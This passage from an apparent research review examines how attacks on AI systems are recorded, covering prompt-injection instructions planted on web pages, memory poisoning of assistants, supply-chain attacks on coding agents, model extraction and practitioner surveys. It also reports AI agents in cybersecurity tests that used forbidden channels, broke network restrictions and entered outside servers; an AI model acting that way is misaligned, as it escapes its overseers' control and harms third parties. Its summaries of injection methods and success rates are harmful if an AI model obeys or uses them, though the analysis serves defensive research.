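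Three language models read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 risks or to none. To measure their errors, a human reviewer labeled 1,200 records, and the team checked another 323 of the models' labels by hand. Of the models' labels for prompt injection, 93% were correct, compared with 13% for weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical representations that software uses to search documents by meaning.

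Lambros and Wilson then corrected the counts for these errors. Suppose the models label 100 records as data leaks, half of those labels are correct, and the models find only a quarter of the real cases. The 50 correct labels are then a quarter of the true total, which must be about 200. The team's statistical model makes this kind of correction for each risk and produces a range of plausible ranks. These are the five largest disagreements, with 90% ranges in parentheses:

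| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks on agents' tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized abuse of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The two rankings agree only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so chance could explain the agreement. Even perfect data would leave some disagreement, because the practitioners scored importance while the records measure frequency, and experts should rank a rare but disastrous risk above a common but minor one.

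### Why the experts and the records disagree

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low rank of prompt injection: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This may be true, but the records can't confirm it because databases of flaws don't list blocked attempts.

Labeling could also explain part of the gap. Each record counts toward only one risk, so a prompt injection that steals data may count as a data leak. Lambros and Wilson found that the models had trouble separating prompt injection from the exposure of hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better injection. A company that runs its own chatbot can also fix a flaw on its servers without publishing an advisory, since customers have nothing to update.

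On prompt injection, research papers are closer to the expert rankings than to the incident records. OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes a user's own attempts to change a model's behavior, so it covers jailbreaks. Most of the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected discuss jailbreaks.

Persistent memory poisoning, which corrupts what an agent has stored for later use, is in the experts' top five but has almost no public incidents. The same is true of attacks on tool interfaces. Lambros and Wilson say that both threats are too new to have left a record, but victims may also not notice them. If novelty is the reason, cases should start to appear as more companies use agents with memory, but if victims can't detect the attacks, the records could stay nearly empty.

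The labels are also especially unreliable for agents. Another OWASP group compiled 46 incidents involving agents, and when Lambros and Wilson had them classified against the same 20 risks, only 26% of the assignments matched.

The two rankings disagree most clearly on misinformation, with a 99% probability that the difference is real. Lambros and Wilson attribute its high rank in the records to the many deepfake and disinformation cases in AIAAIC. They give a similar reason for the 863 incidents of weaponized abuse, a category broad enough to include disinformation and other deepfake harms.

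That explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. AIAAIC supplied only 342 of the labeled records, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from databases of software flaws. A notice about a software bug would rarely describe someone using AI as a weapon, so many of these records are probably mislabeled. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the classifier behind their ranking assigned every record to some risk, even though about 38% of the records in the human-labeled sample belonged to none.

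The correction adds uncertainty. For 16 of the 20 risks, nobody had measured what share of the real cases in AIAAIC the models found, so Lambros and Wilson assumed about 1%, which means each case found counts as about 100. If misinformation is among the 16, its second-place rank may result more from this assumption than from the records.

For three risks, the incident records were too one-sided to give a usable estimate, so OWASP's voters alone decided their places on the combined list. Two of these are data poisoning and "unbounded consumption", which includes most of what researchers call service disruption. OWASP moved unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The records can neither support nor contradict the higher ranking, and researchers rarely study service disruption, so there is little research to check it against.

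Lambros and Wilson describe the expert ranking as robust because four other language models failed to improve on their classifier. But that test concerns the ranking from the records, and a better classifier can't show whether 29 practitioners judged importance correctly. All the classifiers also read the same records, so none could correct for missing ones. The answer key came from a single reviewer, who is also an author of the study. The reviewer's initial answers, given before seeing the models' answers, differed from the models' consensus on 75% of the 1,200 records, and the reviewer ultimately overruled that consensus on 553. Lambros and Wilson call the lack of a second reviewer the study's central limitation.

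OWASP's final list gave the expert votes three quarters of the weight and the incident records one quarter. Even one quarter may be too much, given how the records were collected and labeled. A count of confirmed attacks would test the experts' judgment better, but no public database comes close to providing one.

### How incidents drop out of the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages an incident has to pass before an analyst can count it. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize that an AI system was involved, and create a record that survives. The record must then reach a person willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

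Losses at these stages compound. If 80% of the incidents in one class pass each stage, 26% reach the database. If only 50% of those in another class pass each stage, fewer than 2% reach it. Two equally common attacks with the same number of papers would then have research-to-incident ratios that differ by a factor of about 17.

Attacks on AI systems can easily go unrecorded. Piao and colleagues point out that technical flaws may go unreported because companies fix them quietly or never detect the attacker. Membership inference, for example, can look like ordinary use of a model. If an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a customer list, the company may notice the leak without learning what caused it.

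Misinformation is more likely to make the news because people who spread it want an audience and its political importance attracts reporters. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that databases built on news favor events that are novel, emotional or obviously harmful, and can take months to add them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A hijacked agent at a small firm would probably go unrecorded unless it did something dramatic.

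Gradual harm is especially likely to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that subtle persuasion and growing dependency rarely produce a single event to report. Long-horizon manipulation of an agent is likely to go unrecorded for the same reason.

The people who submit reports also influence the totals. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors who described their methods submitted articles they happened to read. The database had 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 9,218, partly because the OECD uses software to search a news service. That software groups articles only within a four-day window, so a story that reporters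 return to months later can become several incidents.

Even a correct count of entries can be misleading about the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries from 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Some entries described a single case, and others summarized warnings or company statistics. Together they represented roughly 10,000 to 110,000 cases.

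The databases' categories cause a different problem, because most were designed to classify social harms. The MIT scheme that Piao and colleagues used has 23 subcategories, and only one is for attacks on AI systems. Data poisoning, prompt injection, model extraction and service disruption would normally go there, so an analyst can't calculate a separate ratio for each without rereading the reports.

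An incident database may also classify an attack by the harm it caused. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a 2016 entry about a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, with the cause listed as "distributional bias". The description fits Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users deliberately corrupted. If the entry is about Tay, the database lists one of the best-known cases of data poisoning as a bias problem.

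These biases mostly lower the recorded share of technical attacks and raise the share of visible social harm, so they make security research look more misdirected than it is, though nobody has measured by how much. Missing records probably don't fully explain why so few technical attacks are recorded, because attackers also have cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords.

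Following a ratio over time avoids some of these problems, because a bias that stays constant cancels out. But the number of recorded incidents depends on how widely people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm someone reports, and these change over time. If companies deployed twice as many agents and nothing else changed, attacks on agents would double and their research-to-incident ratio might fall, even though attackers had become no better at hijacking them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI can increase the number of reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. A falling ratio is therefore not enough to show that attackers are catching up with research.

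Legal reporting duties won't fill the gap soon. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and the most serious events, and New York's will do the same from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026.

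### Recording what happened to an agent

A news article or a short description of a flaw leaves out most of what an investigator needs to study an incident involving an AI agent. Ezell and colleagues argue that a useful report should include logs of the agent's activity, details of the system and information about its tools. Existing public databases collect none of these. The framework from Ezell and colleagues focuses on incidents without an attacker, such as an agent misunderstanding its task.

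*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to attacks, drawing on advice from 23 experts in universities and industry. It proposes that reports describe the whole sequence of events, because components that each work as intended can cause harm in combination. The table lists some of the information the paper recommends that companies record and what an investigator could learn from it.

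| Information to record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent read from memory or wrote to it | Whether someone tampered with the memory, and when |
| The source and version of outside material | Where a planted instruction came from |
| The autonomy the design allowed, and the autonomy the agent had at the time | Whether a person approved the harmful step |
| The tools available, and the exact requests and responses | Whether a tool failed or the agent misused it |
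| Who started the task and whose permissions the agent used | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Messages between agents | Whether one agent passed malicious instructions to another |

Some of this information would also help count attack classes. A record of who gave an instruction and where it came from would often be enough to distinguish a jailbreak from a prompt injection, which the public databases don't do reliably. Records of memory use could link a harmful action to a message that arrived weeks earlier.

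The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that these logs must include tool requests or changes to memory. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a company might delete the logs before anyone recognizes an attack that built up gradually. Providers also don't have to report that an attacker took control of an agent unless the attack caused a kind of harm listed in the law.

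More detailed logs also create risks. They can contain personal data, trade secrets and the credentials an agent uses to log in to other services. A compromised agent might alter its own logs, so Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store them in a tamper-resistant form. An attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that would not appear in the reports, or cause an incident just to force a competitor to disclose confidential information.

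Pustozerova and colleagues haven't tested their proposal on a set of real incidents, and they leave open which information should be mandatory and how companies could store so much of it efficiently. They point to European aviation as evidence that mandatory reporting can work without punishing the people who report. Aviation authorities there remove identifying details from reports, and AI regulators could do something similar by publishing only broad categories with several incidents in each. But a regulator that withholds categories with too few cases would also hide the first examples of a new attack.

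## What attackers do to deployed systems

Incident databases record few attacks on AI systems and rarely explain how the attacks worked. The companies that run or protect those systems have better evidence but publish only part of it.

### Three case studies from spam and phishing filters

At a research seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that real attackers guess, whereas many papers assume they calculate their attacks from a model's internals. To check this, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for adversarial examples. They found none, so they asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system in commercial use.

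In that month alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to review by hand. The team found that the vast majority of the phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the others relied on simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. The team found no sign that anyone had used gradients, and it published screenshots of 100 evasive pages for other researchers to examine.

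However, a very successful attack would make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, so the page would never reach a reviewer. The 9,000 uncertain samples would mostly include attacks that barely worked or narrowly failed, so they are not the best place to look for a skilled attacker.

Facebook's spam filter illustrates why a calculated attack may not be worth the trouble. It has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The top layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many slightly different messages to see what gets through. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. Many published attacks need a prompt answer to every query, but the filter's verdict depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know which message triggered it, or even that a model was involved.

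The last case study is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect. The team that needed the fewest queries won. The first-placed team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Query counts, which papers usually use to measure an attacker's effort, therefore left out the extra time the winners took. A criminal would have even more reason than a contestant to care about time.

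Apruzzese and colleagues don't claim that no attackers use gradients. They call proving this a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a nearly impossible proof, and recommend research on how to recognize gradient-based attacks after they happen. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so it isn't independent evidence. It also gives a plausible reason, which is that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and these detectors aren't built to answer outsiders' queries.

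### Planted instructions on the public web

Prompt injection is easier to measure because attackers often leave their instructions on public pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of a public web archive from October 2025, covering 1.2 billion addresses, and added results from two services that scan internet servers. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases and reviewed all 31,206 matches. Of these, 15,387 were real instructions to AI systems, on 11,722 pages. The rest were false alarms, such as tutorials.

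In the archive alone, about one page in 124,000 contained such an instruction. An agent's risk could be higher or lower, because agents don't visit pages at random. The search missed disguised instructions and many that weren't in English, so Khodayari and colleagues treat their total as a minimum.

The table sorts the instructions by purpose. The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions had several purposes.

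| Purpose | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, for example by making it output random numbers | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Imposing a different task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing secrets or a system's hidden instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

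About 80% of these instructions came from the websites' own operators, who were not attackers in the usual sense. The most common targets were programs that collect web content. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to an unwanted scraper might call it self-defense. Counting all 15,387 instructions as incidents would include many attempts by site owners to keep scrapers away.

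Repetition also affects the totals, because 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions and one site had 2,180 instructions. Counting websites instead of instructions raises the share involving data theft from 0.1% to a still very small 0.5%, or ten of 2,042 sites.

Many of the instructions are older than the current interest in agents. Among affected pages in the archive that also had a copy saved a year earlier, about 66% already contained an instruction in the earlier copy. Khodayari and colleagues take this as evidence that the instructions last a long time, but they started with pages that still had instructions in October 2025, so they missed instructions that owners had already removed. When they reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared.

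The team tested whether the instructions work by having 13 models summarize 100 of the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, at 8%. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden from human readers, so the instruction looks like part of the article. In six trials, a model recognized the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. The experiment covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to email or payments would follow such instructions.

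Google's search of the same archive also turned up mostly pranks and self-promotion, but it found several pages with commands to delete all the files on a reader's computer. Google thought these commands were unlikely to succeed. The security company Forcepoint reported planted instructions on live sites the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

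Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, found a higher proportion of malicious instructions in data from its own security products. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its detections. The closest category in Khodayari and colleagues' data, attempts to make a system run harmful commands, made up 1%. Security products look for malicious websites, so they would find a higher proportion of malicious instructions than a general crawl.

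Unit 42 rated the severity of each instruction by what its author wanted, because it had little information about which instructions worked. It therefore rated a page that tells visiting AI systems to delete their database as critical, even if no system ever followed the instruction.

### What a browser agent encountered

Crawlers can't see most private documents, email or social media. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pages that a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026.

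The agent's detector had flagged about 603,000 pages. The team added a daily sample of pages with suspicious phrases, which brought the total to 1.15 million, and removed duplicates. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. About 58,000 pages, or 5.3%, got at least four of the six votes. Because all of the pages were already under suspicion, this percentage doesn't measure how often the agent met an injection in ordinary browsing.

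After further checks, 32,187 pages remained. About a quarter were shared documents, emails or social media pages, most of which a public crawl would miss.

Attempts to steal data were also more common than on the public web. Of the 38,675 pages in the full dataset, 6,887 contained instructions meant to steal data, according to labels assigned with the help of language models. Even if these included all 6,488 pages based on an earlier benchmark, at least 399 came from real browsing. That is 1.2% of the real-browsing pages, more than ten times the share that Khodayari and colleagues found.

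The dataset records the requested action but not who planted the instruction, so some of these pages may be tests. Some instructions follow the style of InjecAgent, a research benchmark. Attackers may have copied it, or researchers and curious users may have been trying out the browser.

The next table shows the number of distinct injections by the date the agent first encountered them. A combination consists of an attack type, a position on the page and a goal.

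| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 |
| July–September 21, 2026 | 3,761 | 19 |

The numbers don't show a steady increase, but they aren't good evidence of a decline either. Each injection counts only once, so a text that spread to thousands of new pages in 2026 would add nothing after its first appearance. The totals also depend on how many people used the browser and which pages the team sampled.

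New combinations appeared in every quarter, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that attacks keep diversifying. This is weak evidence, because a running total of combinations can only rise, and a larger sample will keep turning up rare ones even if attackers change nothing. New combinations per 1,000 injections fell from about 21 in late 2025 to five in the most recent period.

The team also replayed the injections, unchanged, against seven models working as agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacks achieved their goals in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. They succeeded much more often when an automated attacker could revise the text after each failure. The low rates may also reflect how the team found the injections. It selected pages using the company's detector and a list of suspicious phrases, so it probably missed subtle injections, which may be the most effective.

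Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 followed at least 20% of the injections, compared with 2% in the replay. The separate test counted partial obedience, such as adding an unrequested message to a correct answer, while the replay counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal. The setups differed in other ways too, but either figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of success it measures.

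Even a 1% success rate could be worthwhile for an attacker. Publishing a web page costs almost nothing, and if 10,000 agents read it, about 100 would follow its instructions. An attacker who emails a single company's assistant would need a much higher success rate.

### Attacks on assistants and coding tools

Case reports can show that an attack happened and how it worked, but not how often such attacks happen, partly because companies tend to publish reports on new kinds of attack. Many of the best-known names in agent security, including EchoLeak and three others that Pustozerova and colleagues list, refer to flaws rather than attacks.

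In July 2025, an attacker inserted text into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, instructing it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon then sent the altered version to customers. The attacker got in through an access token with excessive permissions, an ordinary security mistake. Amazon Web Services (2025) reported in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. Researchers had already warned that planted text could make an agent do damage, but their papers would have been little help in protecting the token.

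The next month, attackers did cause harm with poisoned versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. They exploited a flaw in the project's automated publishing process to release them. The malware stole passwords and keys from developers' computers, and if it found an AI coding assistant, it prompted the assistant to search for valuable files. GitGuardian counted more than 2,000 distinct stolen credentials (*The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack*, 2025).

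The Nx attack doesn't fit the usual attack classes well. The malware was already running on the victim's computer, so it could prompt the assistant directly and the attackers didn't have to hide instructions in a document. It also collected credentials without the assistant's help, so it is hard to tell how much the AI added to the harm. A database could reasonably record the case as theft, a supply-chain attack or misuse of AI.

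Unit 42 reported a different kind of attempt in December 2025, in which a web page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained hidden text telling AI ad reviewers to approve the ad. The page contained 24 such attempts, made in different ways. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported injection aimed at an AI ad reviewer, but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real one.

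The security company Zscaler found two campaigns aimed at agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One was a payment scam on a site that looked like software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first manipulated search engines so that agents would be more likely to find their pages, then hid instructions where people wouldn't see them.

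Almost three years before the first of these reports, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that text on a web page could take control of an application that read it. The advertising and payment scams combined this basic method with older skills, such as manipulating search results. A benchmark that gives an agent a malicious page directly leaves out that part of the attack.

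In the most recent of these methods, companies target an AI assistant's memory. Microsoft (2026) found companies using links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which tells it to remember the company as a source to recommend. Many of the links were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI", so a person who asked for a summary could also cause the assistant to favor the company in later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to a summary by the security company Aviatrix.

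The harm is hard to measure. Microsoft found that some attempts worked better than others, and a user who gets a biased recommendation weeks later has little reason to connect it with a button. The companies seem to have been marketing themselves, much as others try to influence search rankings, but the same method could promote a fraudulent investment or bad medical advice.

Papers had described more elaborate versions of this attack, such as MINJA. These companies only had to ask the assistant to remember something and get the user to press the button.

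Persistent memory poisoning ranked far lower in Lambros and Wilson's incident data than it did among practitioners, yet Microsoft found that at least 31 companies were attempting a mild form of it by early 2026. Microsoft identified them from web patterns and signals from its own security software, which suggests that public databases lack these cases partly because nobody had checked such sources.

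### Distillation and the long wait for model extraction

Researchers studied model extraction for years with little evidence that anyone was using it to harm a company. Extraction was the main topic of eight of the 88 conference papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how researchers design and evaluate these attacks, cites a 2020 paper on extraction with the phrase "Real Threat or Boogeyman?" in its title.

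On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). If the agencies are right, the companies copied valuable abilities by training their own models on the outputs of American models, without breaking into a server or obtaining their parameters.

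The accusation doesn't settle whether these were attacks. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

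Model extraction suggests that an attack can be worth studying even after a long period without incidents, because the incentive to use it can change. Copying an image classifier might have saved a competitor some money, but copying the abilities of a leading language model could save years of work. Researchers who judged the threat only by incidents in 2020 would have underestimated it.

Still, the papers may have predicted little beyond the general idea. Nobody has shown that the accused companies used a published extraction attack. Much of the academic work tries to reproduce a model's behavior with few queries, but a large company can pay for many more. It may also want only some of the model's abilities, such as programming. Defenses that look for the unusual queries used in academic attacks could miss ordinary questions sent in huge numbers.

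The case is also hard to count, because an analyst could record it as one accusation, six companies or millions of queries. Suppose a database held 15 other attacks on AI systems, about the number estimated earlier for the sample that Piao and colleagues used. Extraction would make up 6% of the attacks if the case counted as one accusation, and 29% if it counted as six companies. Extraction accounted for 9% of papers in the conference review, so its research-to-incident ratio would be about 1.5 with the first count, making it look slightly overstudied, or 0.3 with the second, making it look badly neglected.

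### Break-ins without an outside attacker

In several incidents in 2026, AI models taking tests of their cybersecurity skills entered other organizations' computer systems. No outsider had attacked or manipulated the models.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk et al., 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards were looking for the solutions to a benchmark. They communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use and exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past network restrictions. They then broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers, and copied private test data into a public dataset.

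Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

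From Hugging Face's point of view, this was an ordinary break-in, since an intruder got into its servers without permission. But it has no obvious place in taxonomies of attacks on AI, which start with a person who wants to make an AI system fail, leak information or do something prohibited. Here the AI system carried out the attack, and nobody involved wanted it to enter those servers.

These cases are also hard to classify in incident databases. The AI Incident Database might not label the break-ins intentional, because the developers didn't expect them. The agents may have expected them, but it's unclear from the database's definition whether an agent's expectations count. Researchers could reasonably exclude unintentional incidents to focus on attacks, but this could remove some of the year's most serious security incidents.

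Giving the break-ins their own class would put the ratio close to zero, because a count of attack papers would include almost nothing on the topic. Researchers do study models that exceed their instructions, but usually as a problem of AI safety or alignment. An analyst would have to include that work before deciding that the threat is neglected.

A filter that looks for malicious instructions wouldn't have stopped these agents, because nobody had given them any. Isolating test systems from the internet, limiting what an agent can reach, and keeping detailed logs would help whether or not an attacker is involved. Pustozerova and colleagues designed their reporting scheme for agents that an attacker has compromised, but they suggest that the same description of an agent could help investigators when the agent itself caused the incident.

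## What practitioners report about threats and attacker access

Several research teams have put questions to the people who build and defend AI systems. These practitioners can say which attacks worry them and what an outsider could reach in a working system, two things that incident records rarely include.

### Fears and experiences before ChatGPT

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organizations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one, the Microsoft team asked a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security which attack would affect the organization most. Ten organizations chose data poisoning, six chose model theft, and only two chose adversarial examples, although about half of the conference papers from 2019 to 2021 dealt with evasion. The published answers add up to 29 instead of 28, so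 the counts may be slightly off.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered the chatbot Tay, which one financial company mentioned by name. Their study is probably the 2020 one that Apruzzese and colleagues think encouraged the growth in poisoning papers. If both groups are right, Tay's failure in 2016 was still influencing research five years later.

The organizations' concern hadn't led to much spending. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst explained, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

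In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about incidents they had experienced. Twenty-four (17%) said someone had circumvented their AI systems. When asked for details, only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

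Two of the five cases involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. That leaves three cases, or 2% of the sample. In the most detailed one, employees at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data. Few poisoning papers are likely to model this kind of attacker.

Ratings of concern are also hard to interpret because they partly measure how alarming a description sounds. Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the finished model. Respondents rated it lower than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

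In the same survey, people who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried more about them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, but found that concern was associated with a background in security and not with one in machine learning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 24% of practitioners hadn't heard of any of the common attacks it listed, so low concern in such a group is weak evidence that the risk is low.

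In the 2022 survey, respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. Those who dismissed adversarial examples also most often cited lack of access to data. If they were right, many published attacks would fail against their systems even without defenses.

### What an outsider can reach

The same researchers tested this in a second survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 practitioners through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI developers. They didn't pay participants, and they excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 people answered all of them. About half had models in production.

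Each participant picked one project and said whether outsiders could access its training data, parameters, inputs and outputs. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the access assumed in papers on the six most-studied attacks. They counted backdoors separately from poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy. In the sixth attack, attribute inference, the attacker works out a sensitive property of the training data, usually from the model's parameters.

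| Attack | Access the papers assume | Practitioners who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data, and inputs to trigger the backdoor | 4.7% |
| Adversarial example, white-box | Inputs and parameters | 4.1% |
| Adversarial example, black-box | Inputs, usually with outputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
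| Attribute inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

Every attack was feasible against at least one system, so none of the threat models is purely academic. But attacks that need only the normal interface were feasible against about a third of the systems, while those that need the model's parameters or direct access to training data were feasible against fewer than 7%. The second group includes poisoning, the attack organizations feared most in 2020.

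About 4% of participants let outsiders query a model whose parameters were already public. Attackers could try to extract such a model through queries, but they would have no need to because they could download it.

The low figures for training data don't count indirect access. Many companies that keep their final dataset closed still collect some of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant material beforehand. In addition, 48.1% of participants took a model from somebody else, which could already contain a backdoor, and trained it further on their own data. In a review that Grosse and colleagues used, 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied this situation.

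The survey may also understate the danger from people with legitimate access. It distinguished third parties, meaning anyone at all, from employees and clients who use a system under access control, and the table counts only third parties. The table therefore leaves out a paying customer who copies a model or a worker who sabotages labels. Both are plausible attackers, and the worker who sabotages labels appeared in the 2022 survey.

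Practitioners' data also differed from researchers' data. About 53% of participants used inputs with between 10 and 1,000 features, or separate values, and all but the smallest image datasets have more. Most of the conference papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed ran tests on images. An attack that spreads tiny changes over thousands of pixels has far fewer values to change in a table of 50 numbers.

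### How a query limit changes the result

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. One of their main examples is the total number of queries an outsider can make while a system is available. They compared practitioners' answers with the queries needed in 11 papers on black-box adversarial examples and 40 on model extraction.

| Queries | Practitioners whose systems allow them | Adversarial-example papers that need them | Extraction papers that need them |
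|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

An attack that needs 500 queries is in the same range as those in eight of the 11 papers on adversarial examples. It could be tried on between 24.1% and 28.9% of practitioners' systems, because a system that allows more queries also allows 500. The three higher ranges add up to 24.1% of practitioners, and some of the 4.8% who chose the range containing 500 would allow that many too. Counting only that 4.8% would understate the share by a factor of five or six and make most of the research seem to address a rare situation.

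An attack that needs 50,000 queries could be tried on between 16.7% and 24.1% of the systems. If a researcher reduced the requirement to 50 queries, the range would be 28.9% to 44.4%. Needing a thousand times fewer queries would therefore expand the attack's reach, but probably not by much more than a factor of two.

Grosse and colleagues also add up the rows this way for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, and they recommend that researchers aim for that number. Their advice is sound, but the claim that papers study the wrong range is weaker than it first appears. More than a third of the systems apparently allow no queries at all, which is a bigger obstacle for an attacker. Even that figure is uncertain, because the lowest option on the printed questionnaire is "fewer than ten" rather than zero, so some of these systems may allow a few.

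The comparison for poisoning has a similar problem. In the review Grosse and colleagues used, 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered 10–30% of the training data. They say that few practitioners take that much of their data from public sources. But the answer options in the printed questionnaire jump from "10–15%" to "25–50%", so respondents between 15% and 25% had no accurate option. The published figures for companies that use no public data also conflict, implying 82 people in the whole sample but 91 in one part of it.

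A better argument for the same conclusion is that an attacker rarely controls all the public data a company uses. If a company takes half its training data from the web, an attacker who needs to alter 20% of the total would have to control 40% of the web material. The papers that Grosse and colleagues name as exceptions describe much more realistic attacks, which need less than 3% of the data.

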